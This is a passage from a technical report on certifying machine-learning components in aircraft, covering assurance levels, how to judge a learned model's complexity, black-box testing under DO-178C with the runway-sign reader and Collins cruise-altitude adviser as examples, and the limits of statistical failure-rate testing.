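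Safety engineers have also lacked good ways to test such assumptions. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for estimating how likely people are to make errors when operating a particular design. By 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but manufacturers did not have to use them. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop tools for validating assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.

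An adviser's role can also grow after approval. Suppose an airline finds that the cruise-altitude adviser saves fuel, so it tells its pilots to follow the recommendations unless they have a reason not to. Later, the avionics maker adds a button that sends the recommended altitude directly to the autopilot. Each change weakens the pilot's check on the adviser. MCAS's role grew similarly before approval, when Boeing extended it to lower speeds and gave it more authority without changing its class.

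### Keeping the level valid

Defenders of black-box treatment at level D can reply that a level need not be permanent, because engineers can repeat the hazard assessment whenever the use changes. EASA already expects an impact analysis when developers change the hardware or software platform on which a network runs, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. A change of use would need to trigger a reassessment in the same way. The new autopilot button would be a visible design change, but the engineers who set the level might never hear about the airline's instruction to its pilots.

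Monitoring in service could reveal some of these gradual changes. EASA wants developers to record data so that they can monitor safe use, keep the safety assessment up to date and investigate accidents. For the cruise-altitude adviser, useful data would include how often pilots accept recommendations that later turn out to be poor. If they accept nearly all of them, pilots are not an effective check, even if the original assessment assumed they were. But this evidence might come too late for rare and dangerous failures.

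Developers can also limit the use they claim for a component, for example by not connecting it to the autopilot and by stating in the flight manual that its output is only advice. Leaving out the connection is a reliable limit because pilots cannot override it through habit. The statement in the manual is weaker because it cannot ensure that pilots are attentive.

A stricter approach is to set the level as if the pilot accepted every output. The cruise-altitude adviser might still qualify for level D if other safeguards rule out dangerous altitudes, because bad advice would then mostly waste fuel, but the traffic detector would not qualify. If a function still qualifies for level D on that assumption, the case for treating it as a black box doesn't depend on how carefully pilots check its advice.

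## What makes a learned model simple or complex

Once engineers have settled how critical a function is, they still have to judge whether the learned component that performs it is simple or complex. At levels A to C, this judgement decides whether they can rely on evidence about the model alone. Cofer counts a network as simple if it has a simple ODD or is small, a description that runs together four properties:

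- the number and kind of inputs, which determine how many cases a tester would have to run
- the size and shape of the network, which affect how hard it is to analyse
- the variety of operating conditions, which affects how sure engineers can be that they have thought of everything the component will meet
- whether engineers can write correct behaviour as a formula, or as some equally exact rule, so that a tester can tell a right output from a wrong one

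These properties often go together. A network for landing by camera has thousands of inputs and many weights, and it has to work in varied weather, but no formula defines what a runway looks like. Cofer gives size and requirements as the reasons perception is the hardest use to verify. But a component can be simple in one respect and complex in another, in which case calling it "simple" does not tell engineers which evidence they can get.

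### Counting the inputs

Suppose a tester divides each numerical input into 100 steps and runs every combination. Each extra input multiplies the work by 100.

| Inputs | Combinations | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 10⁴ | A hundredth of a second |
| 5 numbers | 10¹⁰ | Under 3 hours |
| 10 numbers | 10²⁰ | About 3 million years |
| Greyscale image, 64 by 64 pixels | 256⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ | Out of reach |

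Faster computers barely move the limit. A machine a thousand times faster would still need about 3,000 years for ten inputs.

Checking every input combination is feasible for real collision-avoidance networks. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes of the ACAS X family. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. Each HCAS network takes the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading as inputs. With 32 distances and 41 values for each angle, it has 53,792 input combinations. Each VCAS network takes four inputs and has 4,053,465 combinations, which would take about four seconds to check at the rate above. For the full ACAS Xu specification, Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion combinations for each part of the system, which would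 take about 20 minutes.

Part of this simplicity comes from the design. HCAS consists of 40 networks, one for each pairing of eight values of time to closest approach with five previous advisories. This split gives each network fewer inputs but does not reduce the total of about 2.2 million input combinations. HCAS also holds the speeds of both aircraft at a single value. Fixing the speeds does remove cases, but a version for real aircraft would have to include them.

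The count also depends on the step size. The 41 bearings in HCAS are nine degrees apart on average, and someone has to judge whether that is fine enough. Testing every value of a 32-bit number would take about 72 minutes for one input and about 585,000 years for two. Engineers can therefore test even a two-input network only if they round its inputs to a grid or find some other argument for what happens between the grid points.

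The kind of input also affects a model's complexity. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, but a network receives them as two numbers far apart. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this artificial jump makes HCAS harder to learn than VCAS, whose inputs do not wrap around.

The figure for images arguably exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of those 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ images are noise that no camera will ever record. Cofer raises the possibility of measuring completeness in "scenario space" instead of "pixel space". Engineers would describe a scene by a few variables, such as distance from the runway, height, visibility and the angle of the sun, and generate images from them. Ten variables with ten values each give 10¹⁰ scenes, which a computer could get through in about four months at a thousand scenes a second.

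This makes the task look manageable, but it supports a weaker argument. Many different images fit the same scene, with different tyre marks on the runway or raindrops on the lens, so testing one image covers only a sample of them. The engineers also have to know that their ten variables include everything that affects the network. For a numerical network they can read the list of inputs from the design, but here they have to write the list themselves.

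### The size of the network

A network can be large even though its input space is small. Christensen and colleagues compare their 40 HCAS networks, which together need about 3 megabytes, with those of an earlier ACAS Xu study, whose parameters took up between 122 and 218 megabytes. Yet the earlier study checked its networks over only three varying inputs.

A network's size therefore reflects how engineers built it more than how hard its task is. Bigger networks also did not reliably perform better. When Christensen and colleagues varied the architecture, networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. Wider layers brought little improvement, and deeper networks typically made more errors.

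### Varied conditions and vague tasks

In the ADIMA lighting system, the small network that identifies a light's colour operates under varied conditions, because people can plug anything into a socket, including motors. By contrast, a camera that checks identical parts under a fixed lamp could produce a huge number of different images, but the ones it actually takes hardly vary.

Road traffic is about as varied as any setting. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that testers cannot list every conceivable driving situation. Carmakers often use classification trees, which divide the inputs into branches and help testers cover them systematically. The paper finds that these trees are not general enough to describe complex ODDs.

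The last property, whether engineers can state the right answer, is a matter of degree. It is relatively easy for HCAS and VCAS, whose networks compress large lookup tables that engineers calculated by scoring the likely consequences of each possible advisory. Each network must agree with its table at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues checked every point and found that the HCAS networks agreed at 99.65% of them on average, and they could list every exception. This check shows how closely a network matches its table, but the table could still give bad advice.

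For other tasks, engineers can state only part of what they want, such as "turn away from a nearby intruder", or can only collect examples that people have labelled. For some tasks, people do not even agree on the right answers. For example, a network might use heart rate, blink rate and hours since the last rest to decide whether a pilot is too tired to fly. If each input were divided into 100 steps, a computer could run all million combinations in a second. The testers would then know the network's output for every combination, but in many cases no expert could say whether that output was right.

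Chess is the opposite case. Its rules are exact and its conditions never change, but AVSI puts its search space, the tree of possible moves and replies, at 10¹²³. AVSI suggests search space as one measure of complexity, along with sensor data rate and the computing power needed for training. All three indicate how hard a task is to learn. They are less useful to a verifier because, as AVSI notes, a network may need far less computing power once its weights are fixed.

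| Component | Inputs | Network | Conditions | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | Three numbers | Small | Limited | Exact table |
| Earlier ACAS Xu networks | A few numbers | Large | Limited | Exact table |
| ADIMA colour network | Electrical measurements | Small | Anything in the socket | Known for the lights in the data |
| Tired-pilot network (imagined) | Three numbers | Small | Varied | Disputed |
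| Parts camera (imagined) | Many pixels | Large | Narrow | Inspectors' labels |
| Landing by camera | Many pixels | Large | Varied | People's labels |

Only the first two of these components let a developer run every case on a reasonable grid and know the right answer each time. For a critical function, having few inputs and an exact rule matters more than having a small network, and removing neurons does not make up for having too many inputs or no exact rule.

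### Two older rules that tie simplicity to testing

Aviation had a working definition of simplicity long before regulators wrote guidance on learned components. DO-254, the industry guidance for airborne electronic hardware, dates from 2000 and divides custom chips and similar devices into simple and complex. Under the current American wording, in FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), a device is complex unless a technical assessment shows that "a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses" can establish "correct functional performance under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior".

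EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* uses matching language. *Section 2 Chapter 13* from DASA, the Australian defence aviation regulator, likewise bases the distinction on how feasible it is to achieve acceptable verification coverage by deterministic means. All three regulators thus define a device's simplicity by what a verifier can do with it.

The FAA lists features to consider, including the number of functions, interfaces and internal states, and whether the parts work independently. It sets no numerical limits, and developers may propose other criteria. Some of these features would mislead an engineer who applied them to a network. An image classifier looks simple because it has one function, one camera interface and no internal states to track. But its layers are not independent, since each depends on the one before, and it clearly fails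 the overall test. The FAA also warns that a device made entirely of simple items may itself be complex. For HCAS, engineers would therefore have to test the logic that chooses between the 40 networks as well as each network.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a stricter rule. Reactors often rely on several copies of a safety system, and a design defect present in every copy could disable them all at once. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), also known as BTP 7-19, tells the agency's reviewers when they can set this danger aside. One way is through testing that covers "every possible combination of inputs, including every possible sequence of inputs", every executable logic path and every transition between modes of operation. Testers must check all outputs in every case. Unused inputs are exempt if the system can force them to a safe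 state. The NRC expects few designs to qualify this way, since it says digital systems generally cannot be fully tested unless they are relatively simple.

The rule was not written with networks in mind, and parts of it are easy for them to meet. Covering a network's logic paths is as easy as structural coverage and proves as little. Sequences of inputs are also less of a problem than in much conventional software, because the output of a frozen network without memory depends only on its current input. HCAS depends on the past only through the previous advisory, which has five possible values that a tester can try in turn.

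Covering the input combinations is the hard part. In a comment on a draft that the NRC published, a reviewer objected that an analog input, such as a continuously varying voltage, has an infinite number of test points. The 2024 text requires testing such inputs across and beyond their entire operating range, but doesn't specify how far apart the test points may be. Read literally, the rule would exclude almost any network that takes physical measurements as input. If regulators accept a grid of test points, the rule would admit HCAS, and the dispute would then be about the grid's spacing.

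### How complexity weakens a safety argument

The hardware and nuclear rules say when testing can be complete. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain what goes wrong when it cannot be. They express the safety of a model M as a contract:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i that meets the assumptions A about the ODD and the surrounding system, the model's output must satisfy the guarantees G. For HCAS, the assumptions would include the range of distances, and the guarantee would be agreement with the table. Burton and Herd expect some errors to remain in realistic applications. The developer then has to show that the contract holds with a high enough probability, weighting each input by how often it occurs in service.

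Complexity can undermine every part of this contract. In a complex environment such as city traffic, nobody can list all the inputs or say exactly how often each one occurs. A complex task makes the guarantees hard to state. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they have managed to specify. In their example, a pedestrian appears in an image only as a pattern across many pixels, so engineers cannot define "pedestrian" pixel by pixel. Engineers also cannot predict how a complex model will respond to inputs they have not tried. Imperfect sensors and incomplete data add further uncertainty.

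A measured failure rate can be misleading just because some inputs are more common in service than in the test set. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of daytime images and 10% of night images. A test set with 900 daytime images and 100 night images would give a failure rate of about 1.9%. If half of the driving in service is at night, the true rate is 5.5%. Testing on more images in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 1.9%.

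Burton and Herd therefore separate doubts that statistics can express, such as the width of a confidence interval, from doubts about whether the evidence is complete and whether engineers understand the situation that produced it. They consider safety arguments for learned components especially sensitive to the second kind. Extra testing does little to reduce those doubts unless engineers also learn more about the environment from it.

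They also warn against a mismatch between model and task. A large network trained on a simple task may fit noise in its data, while a network too small for its task may miss important relationships. A rule that rewarded small networks could therefore push developers towards models that are easy to analyse but often wrong. Testing would expose the errors in a model with three inputs and an exact table to check against, but many could go unnoticed in a model that takes images.

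Their account sorts the sources of doubt but does not yield a score, so engineers still have to judge how serious each one is. Burton and Herd cite earlier work in which researchers built a convincing argument for a simple learned function because they could establish the relevant properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. In 2023 the two saw no industry consensus on which methods were sufficient for evaluating learned functions in safety-critical uses.

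### The missing threshold

No regulator or standards body has set a number of inputs, neurons or conditions at which a learned model becomes complex. One candidate measure from learning theory is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of model could label in every possible way. For a straight line that separates points on a page, it is three. Burton and Herd note that the VC dimension is hard to measure for real models. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges that the error limits from such theory are typically too loose for large networks.

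*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical measure of complexity, the type of model. It puts linear and logistic regression at level 1, decision trees and random forests at level 2, and neural networks at level 3. Higher levels call for more validation, even at DAL D, where Cofer's approach does not distinguish models by complexity.

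The scheme is easy to apply but too crude to serve as a threshold for critical functions. It puts an HCAS network at the same level as Sridhar and colleagues' test case, a system that recognises military and civilian vehicles in images. A random forest with thousands of trees and hundreds of inputs would rank as less complex than either. The type of model may indicate how easily people can interpret it, but it does not reflect the number of inputs or how clear the task is.

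*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) measures the operational design domain (ODD) instead. EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level of completeness", but there is no standard method for showing that it does. The paper divides each variable into intervals and counts the combinations that at least one test has reached. For a vertical collision-avoidance system with five variables, there were initially 55,296,000 combinations. Ignoring differences in the previous advisory and in the intruder's vertical speed, which the scenarios held fixed, reduced this to 192,000.

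They then used the physics of the encounter to remove more combinations. If two aircraft are ten seconds from their closest approach and the vertical gap between them can close by at most 3,200 feet a minute, only height differences up to about 630 feet can still lead to a near collision. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2.62% of those combinations. The researchers had not designed the earlier scenarios for coverage, and the method lists the combinations that are missing.

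The method gives regulators something definite to examine, but the count depends heavily on what engineers leave out. In VCAS, the previous advisory determines which of nine networks runs. With the previous advisory left out, tests could cover every remaining combination while running only one network. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, because a faulty network could tell one of them to turn back towards the other. Stefani and colleagues say they aimed to demonstrate the process, not the particular numbers. They also describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient, since a combination counts as covered after one test, whether or not the model behaves correctly throughout it.

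Without a numerical threshold, two regulators could classify the same network differently, and a developer might learn only after training that the regulator considers the network complex. Developers also have a strong reason to argue that their products are simple. The history of DO-254 suggests that the distinction can work without such a threshold. Under that standard, the developer has to justify a claim of simplicity, and a device that cannot meet the test for simplicity counts as complex by default.

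Complex hardware, however, has an accepted route to level A through a more demanding development process, so a borderline device means extra work for its developer. A borderline learned model may have no route to level A without changes to the system around it. The classification therefore matters more for learned models, and reviewers have much less experience to guide them.

A single numerical threshold would probably make matters worse. A limit of five inputs would classify the tired-pilot network as simple, while a limit on neurons would classify some large networks as complex even though engineers can test them on a complete grid. Regulators could instead apply the DO-254 test directly. The developer would choose exhaustive testing or proof, state the grid to be tested or the property to be proved, and show that the method can cover the whole ODD. If the developer could not do this,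 the model would count as complex, however small it was.

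## Testing the model as a black box when criticality is low

Regulators accepted treating software as a black box at level D long before anyone proposed using neural networks in aircraft. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, requires so little at this level that developers can meet most of the technical objectives for any kind of software by checking its outputs.

### What DO-178C asks at each level

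In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, the NASA researcher Holloway counts the objectives at each level and provisionally sorts them into three groups. Some concern whether the finished software is correct. Others concern how much confidence the evidence deserves, for example whether the tests ran every statement. The rest set the context, for example by requiring a plan agreed with the regulator.

| Level | Objectives | Correctness | Confidence | Context |
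|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 21 | 36 | 14 |
| B | 69 | 20 | 35 | 14 |
| C | 63 | 18 | 31 | 14 |
| D | 26 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These totals differ slightly from Rushby's, which were for the older DO-178B. Moving from level A to level C removes only eight objectives, while moving from C to D removes 37.

Of the 26 objectives left at level D, four concern development, six concern configuration management (keeping track of versions), and seven concern planning, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. The other nine concern verification, out of 43 verification objectives in the whole document. Going by the 2021 analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues, developers have to show that:

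- the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, and are accurate and consistent (three objectives)
- the finished program meets those requirements, copes with abnormal inputs and works on the computer that will fly (three objectives)
- the tests cover every high-level requirement
- any file of settings that the program reads is correct and complete
- any barriers between this software and software of other levels hold

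In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, an interview by Wong, Romanski, a certification specialist, explains that high-level requirements describe what software should do at its boundary with the rest of the system. They need not reflect how the program is built, so a tester can check them by supplying inputs and reading outputs. Developers at level D do not have to verify low-level requirements, review source code or measure structural coverage, which are the tasks that require looking inside the program.

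### Why nobody has to look inside

This arrangement confused applicants under DO-178B, which required Level D developers to have low-level requirements, an architecture and source code but had no objective for verifying them. In an order to its certification staff, the FAA (2003) explained that developers implicitly satisfy the objectives for having these items by showing that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. For example, if a working program exists, its source code must exist. The FAA told reviewers not to assess the quality or content of these items, except where the barriers between software of different levels depended on them.

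The FAA wrote this guidance for existing software not developed to DO-178B, including commercial off-the-shelf products. It described the main purpose of level D as "a thorough investigation of the functional behavior of the software", together with configuration control. The FAA (2018) has since replaced the order, but DO-178C follows similar reasoning. It no longer lists low-level requirements or source code as separate objectives at level D, although it still requires an architecture.

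An example in the 2003 order shows what a developer must prove before treating a component as a black box. Suppose a navigation system runs on a commercial operating system. Losing navigation would be a minor failure, but displaying a misleading position would usually be a major one. The operating system needs only level D treatment if the developer can show that its failures can cause a loss of navigation but never a misleading position. Limited evidence about the operating system is acceptable only because there is strong evidence about the rest of the system.

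Holloway reconstructs the argument behind level D in two steps: the high-level requirements correctly express what the system needs, and the finished program meets those requirements. The argument assumes that the system requirements are valid and that level D was assigned correctly. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), the final report of the same project, lists the reliance on a separate safety process and on the system requirements as its first two observations about whether DO-178C is adequate.

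### Fitting a network into level D

Dmitriev and colleagues worked out in 2021 how a frozen network could meet these objectives. Their workflow depends on where the network sits among the documents:

1. Engineers write requirements for the network in ordinary text. These count as both system requirements and high-level software requirements.
2. They train the network as part of system development, before the software work begins.
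3. They hand the trained network to the software team as its low-level requirements. The network is a list of arithmetic operations, so programmers can write code from it directly.
4. Testers check the finished program against the text written in step 1.

The problems with tracing weights and measuring coverage remain, but they affect only tasks that level D developers do not have to do.

Because weights are numbers, a developer could also store them in a settings file that the program reads. DO-178C would then require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for large networks and rule the option out, so the same weights can pass or fail depending on how the developer classifies them.

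This classification has a precedent. A supplement to DO-178C on model-based development lets engineers use an executable model as low-level requirements. A network's weights also define its function, as a design does, whereas a settings file normally adjusts a function designed elsewhere. The classification seems reasonable, but it needed a regulator's agreement. In March 2022, Schumann told the European working group on machine learning that no recognised means of compliance existed for such systems, even at low criticality (*Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, 2022).

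### A network that reads runway signs

In 2022, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied their workflow to an image network in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. The network was part of a hypothetical system that finds and reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. With the same network, the system belongs at level D if it reads signs aloud to the pilot, at level C if it warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign and then brakes, and at level A or B if it steers an autonomous aircraft by the signs.

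The team built the level D version. It scales the camera image to 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, which gives the network 49,152 input values. That many inputs make the network a complex component on Cofer's chart, unlike the small numerical network in the cruise-altitude adviser. The network, a compact design called YOLOv2, draws a box around each sign and classifies the sign as mandatory (red) or informational (yellow). Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words.

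Some of the task's requirements cover the conditions: clear visibility, normal light, and signs less than 75 metres away and no more than 20 degrees to either side. Others cover performance, including a "precision" of at least 95%. The team chose the numbers arbitrarily because they had no real aircraft to base them on.

No public collection of airport-sign images was available, so the team generated about 1,000 with a flight simulator, using four American airports in different weather and at different times of day. They kept 500 and randomly assigned 55% to training, 15% to tuning and 30% to testing. They also hand-labelled about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube.

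In the normal tests, a detection counted as correct if the class was right and the network's box overlapped the true box by more than 50%. The abnormal tests used poor light, poor visibility and objects that had text on them but were not signs. The network passed these tests if it reported nothing or correctly detected a sign that was present.

At first, the network did worse on the test images than on the images used for tuning. The team found that the most common causes of failure were too few training images for certain conditions and badly placed labels. They corrected the data and repeated the tests until the network passed, with a final score of over 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

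That score is encouraging, but it probably overstates the network's performance. The team used test failures to decide what to fix, so the test images were no longer fully independent unless the last round used fresh ones. Roughly 200 images are also far too few to establish a low failure rate. After testing with the real images, the team trained the network further on them, so testing a later version would require new ones.

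The definition of precision is a bigger weakness. Dmitriev and colleagues divided correct detections by the number of signs actually present, which is usually called recall. A network that found all 100 signs in a set of images and also put boxes around 20 advertisements would score 100%. The abnormal tests could catch some of these false alarms, but a network that reported nothing would pass every one of them, because reporting nothing is always acceptable in those tests. Accepting this is defensible for a system that only helps an attentive pilot, but reporting nothing in fog could be the most dangerous failure for a system that should brake the aircraft before it enters a runway.

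### How the reader met the level D objectives

The team compared its work with the 11 level D objectives for development and verification that it considered relevant.

| Objective | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Develop high-level requirements | Wrote them as text and counted the training images as part of them |
| Report new requirements to the safety assessment | Considered them when choosing the level; made no formal assessment |
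| Develop a software architecture | Treated the network as a single module that needed no breakdown |
| Produce the program and load it on the target computer | Left out as conventional work |
| Comply with system requirements | Used one set of requirements for both purposes; reviewed the training images against it |
| Make requirements accurate and consistent | Had colleagues review the text and the images |
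| Trace to system requirements | Used one set for both purposes; reviewed which images belonged to which requirement |
| Show that the program meets its requirements | Ran the normal tests on a PC |
| Show that it copes with abnormal inputs | Ran the abnormal tests on a PC |
| Show that it works on the target computer | Left out as conventional work |
| Cover every high-level requirement with tests | Sorted test images into folders by requirement; had colleagues check them |

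Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet all the necessary objectives, although they did not meet every one themselves. Their study shows that black-box methods can be applied to an image network without changing the standard. No regulator approved the result, so the study leaves open whether one would find the evidence sufficient.

If training images count as requirements, someone has to review them. People can check whether each of a few hundred images is correctly labelled and belongs in the set, but a project with a million images would have to rely on samples or automated checks.

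### Two black boxes for level C

The same network could not move up to level C on its own, because developers at that level must verify low-level requirements and measure statement coverage. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) therefore added a second network and a monitor that compares the two. They argue that the rules for independent channels allow each network to stay at level D while the whole system reaches level C.

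The team tried to make the two networks fail independently. The first has a 19-layer core, runs in MATLAB and was trained on data from one flight simulator. The second has a 50-layer core, runs in Python and was trained on data from another simulator. Different people built them, and the requirements call for different hardware. The team also tagged images by airport, weather, time of day and camera position so a tool could count the images for each condition. In one listing, 228 images showed fair weather but only 48 showed snow.

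The monitor passes on the first network's answer if both networks report the same class of sign and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The team measured overlap by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and set the minimum at 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can share slightly less than half their area and still meet that minimum. The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, so it gives little indication of how many dangerous errors the monitor would catch.

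Of the 23 further objectives analysed for level C, 14 were met directly and four were covered by testing the network model instead of the final program. The remaining five were met by relying on the two-network design. They include tracing low-level requirements and achieving statement coverage, the tasks that would have required understanding the network's interior.

The upgrade uses two networks and treats both as black boxes. Its value depends on the networks making different mistakes. Using different simulators and architectures makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. If both networks missed a snow-covered sign, for instance, they would agree that there was no sign, and the monitor would have no disagreement to flag.

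### Collins's Recommended Cruise Level

Collins did obtain a regulator's agreement for its small cruise-altitude adviser, which it calls Recommended Cruise Level. It used the FAA's issue paper process, in which an applicant and the agency settle a certification question that existing rules do not answer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company began with a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD
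- the training data, including how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which records the agreed method of compliance. It applies to several FAA Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for types of equipment. The work was slow for such a modest function. At the 2025 panel that Evans reported on, Kyle Ford of Collins said the company had worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. Later applicants may need less time, since Collins and the FAA had to decide what evidence was needed as well as produce it.

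An approved issue paper settles how a company may show compliance, but aircraft may not yet be flying with the function. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that Recommended Cruise Level has entered service, and neither account gives accuracy figures or the number of tests. The project is therefore good evidence that a regulator will accept this kind of documentation, but it does not yet show how the function performs in service.

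### The minimum evidence for a black box

The Collins white paper closely matches the short list Cofer proposed in 2023, and DO-178C adds configuration control. Together, they suggest the following minimum for a learned component at level D, illustrated here with the sign reader.

| Evidence | Why it is needed | In the runway-sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Shows that a wrong output has only minor effects | Informal |
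| Stated ODD | Defines the conditions in which the test results apply | Clear visibility, signs within 75 metres |
| Record of training | Shows what the network learned from | About 275 simulated images |
| Separate test data | Shows performance on inputs the network did not learn from | About 150 simulated and 50 real images |
| Basic description | Identifies the network and how it works in outline | YOLOv2 with frozen weights, one image at a time |
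| Configuration control | Shows that the tested version is the one that flies | Version control and recorded baselines |

Without a stated operational design domain (ODD), a test result has no clear meaning. A score of 99% in clear weather gives no reason to trust the reader in fog, and a pilot needs to know that. Separate test data matter because a network can score well on its training images by memorising them. If frames from the same video are in both the training and test sets, the test may also reward memorisation.

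Even when a model is treated as a black box, a basic description of it helps a reviewer decide whether the tests were of the right kind. The sign reader processes each image separately, so single images are fair tests. If it remembered earlier images, testers would need whole sequences, and a reviewer could not tell from a list of test scores whether it did.

Configuration control is the one area where requirements are not reduced for level D. Holloway notes that the same six objectives apply as at higher levels. They matter even more for a network, because retraining with ten extra images could change every weight without changing the source code, and the old test results would then be for a different network. The developer has to preserve the weights, data, settings and tool versions together. For level C, Dmitriev and colleagues used an extension to their version-control system, because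 such systems can handle large collections of images poorly.

### Behaviour nobody asked for

Requirements-based tests can miss behaviour that no requirement mentions. A sign reader might mistake the lettering on a fuel truck for a taxiway sign, but only at dusk and from a certain angle. If nobody thought to test that combination, the sign reader would pass. The level D objectives do not require anyone to look for such behaviour.

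Defenders of black-box treatment can reply that the safety assessment has already found that a fault's effects would be minor, whether it comes from a coding mistake, a gap in the requirements or a strange combination of weights. Conventional level D software can also contain hidden functions that nobody looked for, and regulators tolerate them because the effects would be minor there too. Ford made a similar point at the panel, saying that Collins verifies a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety".

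The reply works only if the assessment considered every output the component could produce, including absurd ones. Engineers can often do this even for a very complex network, because the outputs may be simple when the inputs are not. The sign reader accepts a vast number of different images, but its network can output only boxes and two classes of sign. The cruise-altitude adviser can output only an altitude. Engineers can work through the possible wrong outputs and consider what a pilot would do with each, without knowing which inputs would trigger them. This is probably the best justification for ignoring complexity at level D. It is weaker for a component with open-ended outputs, such as one that writes free text for the crew, because nobody could list every text it might produce.

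The good record of conventional software may not carry over to neural networks. The FAA remarked in 2003 that many developers might choose to do more than level D requires. Even those who do the minimum usually employ programmers who understand the code they wrote, which gives some protection against odd behaviour, although no level D objective measures that understanding. A network's developers don't have similar knowledge of what each weight does, so the same 26 objectives may provide less assurance for a network.

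Developers can make up some of the difference with little extra work. Ordinary software could reject any recommended altitude that is above the aircraft's ceiling or too low for the terrain, regardless of how the network produced it. For the sign reader, the team could count false alarms in the normal tests and add a requirement that limits them. Testers would then have a reason to look for failures like the fuel truck.

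## How much safety testing alone can show

Level D tests show whether a component met its requirements on the inputs that testers chose, but not how often it will fail in service. A sign reader that passes 200 test images might fail once in 100 images or once in a million. To estimate a failure rate, engineers need statistical testing, in which they sample each kind of input as often as it occurs in use and count the failures. This method works on a black box of any complexity, so in principle it could justify black-box treatment above level D too, but the strictest targets require more tests than anyone can run.

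### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect run leaves open at 95% confidence, engineers set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. A component that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would have only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000, and a worse component would have a smaller chance.

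The 95% confidence level describes how demanding the test is, not the probability that the component is good, which also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the test. Failures raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n with one failure in n trials and about 6.3/n with two.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Applied to the probabilities that aviation attaches to levels A to D, it gives these test lengths:

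| Level | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Testing can reach the level D figure easily and the level C figure with effort. Even an entire fleet cannot fly enough hours to reach the level A figure. The 100 aircraft in Rushby's example fly about 10 million hours over their working lives, which is one three-hundredth of what the rule requires.

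### Test counts in an industrial standard

Some industries accept this kind of evidence. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4 (the strictest). An advisory annex in Part 7 gives the failure-free history that existing software would need at each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the figures for 95% confidence, shown below.

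| SIL | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

These counts come from applying the zero-failure rule to the strict end of each band. The SIL 4 count, for example, is 3 divided by 10⁻⁵, or 300,000.

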